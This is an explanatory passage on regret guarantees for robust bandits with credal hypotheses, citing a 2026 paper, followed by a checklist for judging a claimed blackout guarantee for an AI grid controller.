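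Suppose a hypothesis fixes the average total of wind and solar power for each setting of a grid, but not how the total divides between the two. The value of a setting is its average reward under the worst division. If h*(x) is the true credal set for arm x, the best value is

$$V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

where r is the reward. The learner's regret after T rounds is TV* minus its expected total reward. To keep the regret low, the learner has to find out how the total depends on the setting, but it doesn't have to predict the weather.

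*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a case in which unknown linear equations limit the average outcome. Its regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round falls below 0.01 after about 10,000 rounds. The constants depend on the dimensions and on how sharply the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

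Their simpler warm-up algorithm, with regret of order T^(2/3), shows how such a learner differs from a verifier. It starts with a set that contains no possible outcomes and enlarges the set when an average of several observations falls outside it. Until then, its estimates of the worst case can be too optimistic. This optimism encourages useful exploration, because the learner gains information whenever results are worse than it estimated. A verifier has to start with every possible outcome and remove only those that the data rule out.

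A learner with low regret can also make serious mistakes. Kosoy quotes a lower bound for ordinary bandits, in which each credal set contains only one distribution. With ten arms, a million rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, every learner loses at least 316 units of expected reward in some environment. That is acceptable for choosing advertisements, but not when a single mistake could cause a nuclear accident. Bandits also have no lasting state, so these results don't cover actions that make recovery impossible.

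A credal hypothesis doesn't have to be a complete model, but the part it specifies still has to be true. If the part it leaves open can cause a disaster under every action, V* is low and small regret guarantees little. A safety case would need a hypothesis that is broad enough to be true and still rules out the disaster for at least one available action.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

Suppose a company claims that its AI controller has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout on any given day. Its evidence is a world model that correctly predicted the next minute in 99.9% of ten million logged minutes (19 years of operation). If a claim like this leaves any of the questions below unanswered, its probability is an estimate, not a guarantee.

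| Check | Question to ask | Problem with the blackout claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who chose the actions in the data, and could they reset the system? | Human operators avoided overloads, so the log contains few of them. |
| Target | Does the bound cover the harm itself, for this controller? | The 99.9% is an average accuracy over predictions, not a blackout probability. |
| Horizon | How do errors add up over the whole period? | Errors of 0.001 per minute can add up to 1.44 over a day, which leaves any blackout probability possible. |
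| Structural assumption | What connects the data to states that nobody has observed? | The model assumes that power lines fail independently at a given load. |
| Evidence for it | Which test or design fact supports the assumption, and how large an error could it miss? | Nobody checked whether storms disable several lines at once. |
| Shift | What will the new controller, its users or the environment change? | The controller saves money by running lines closer to their limits than the operators did. |
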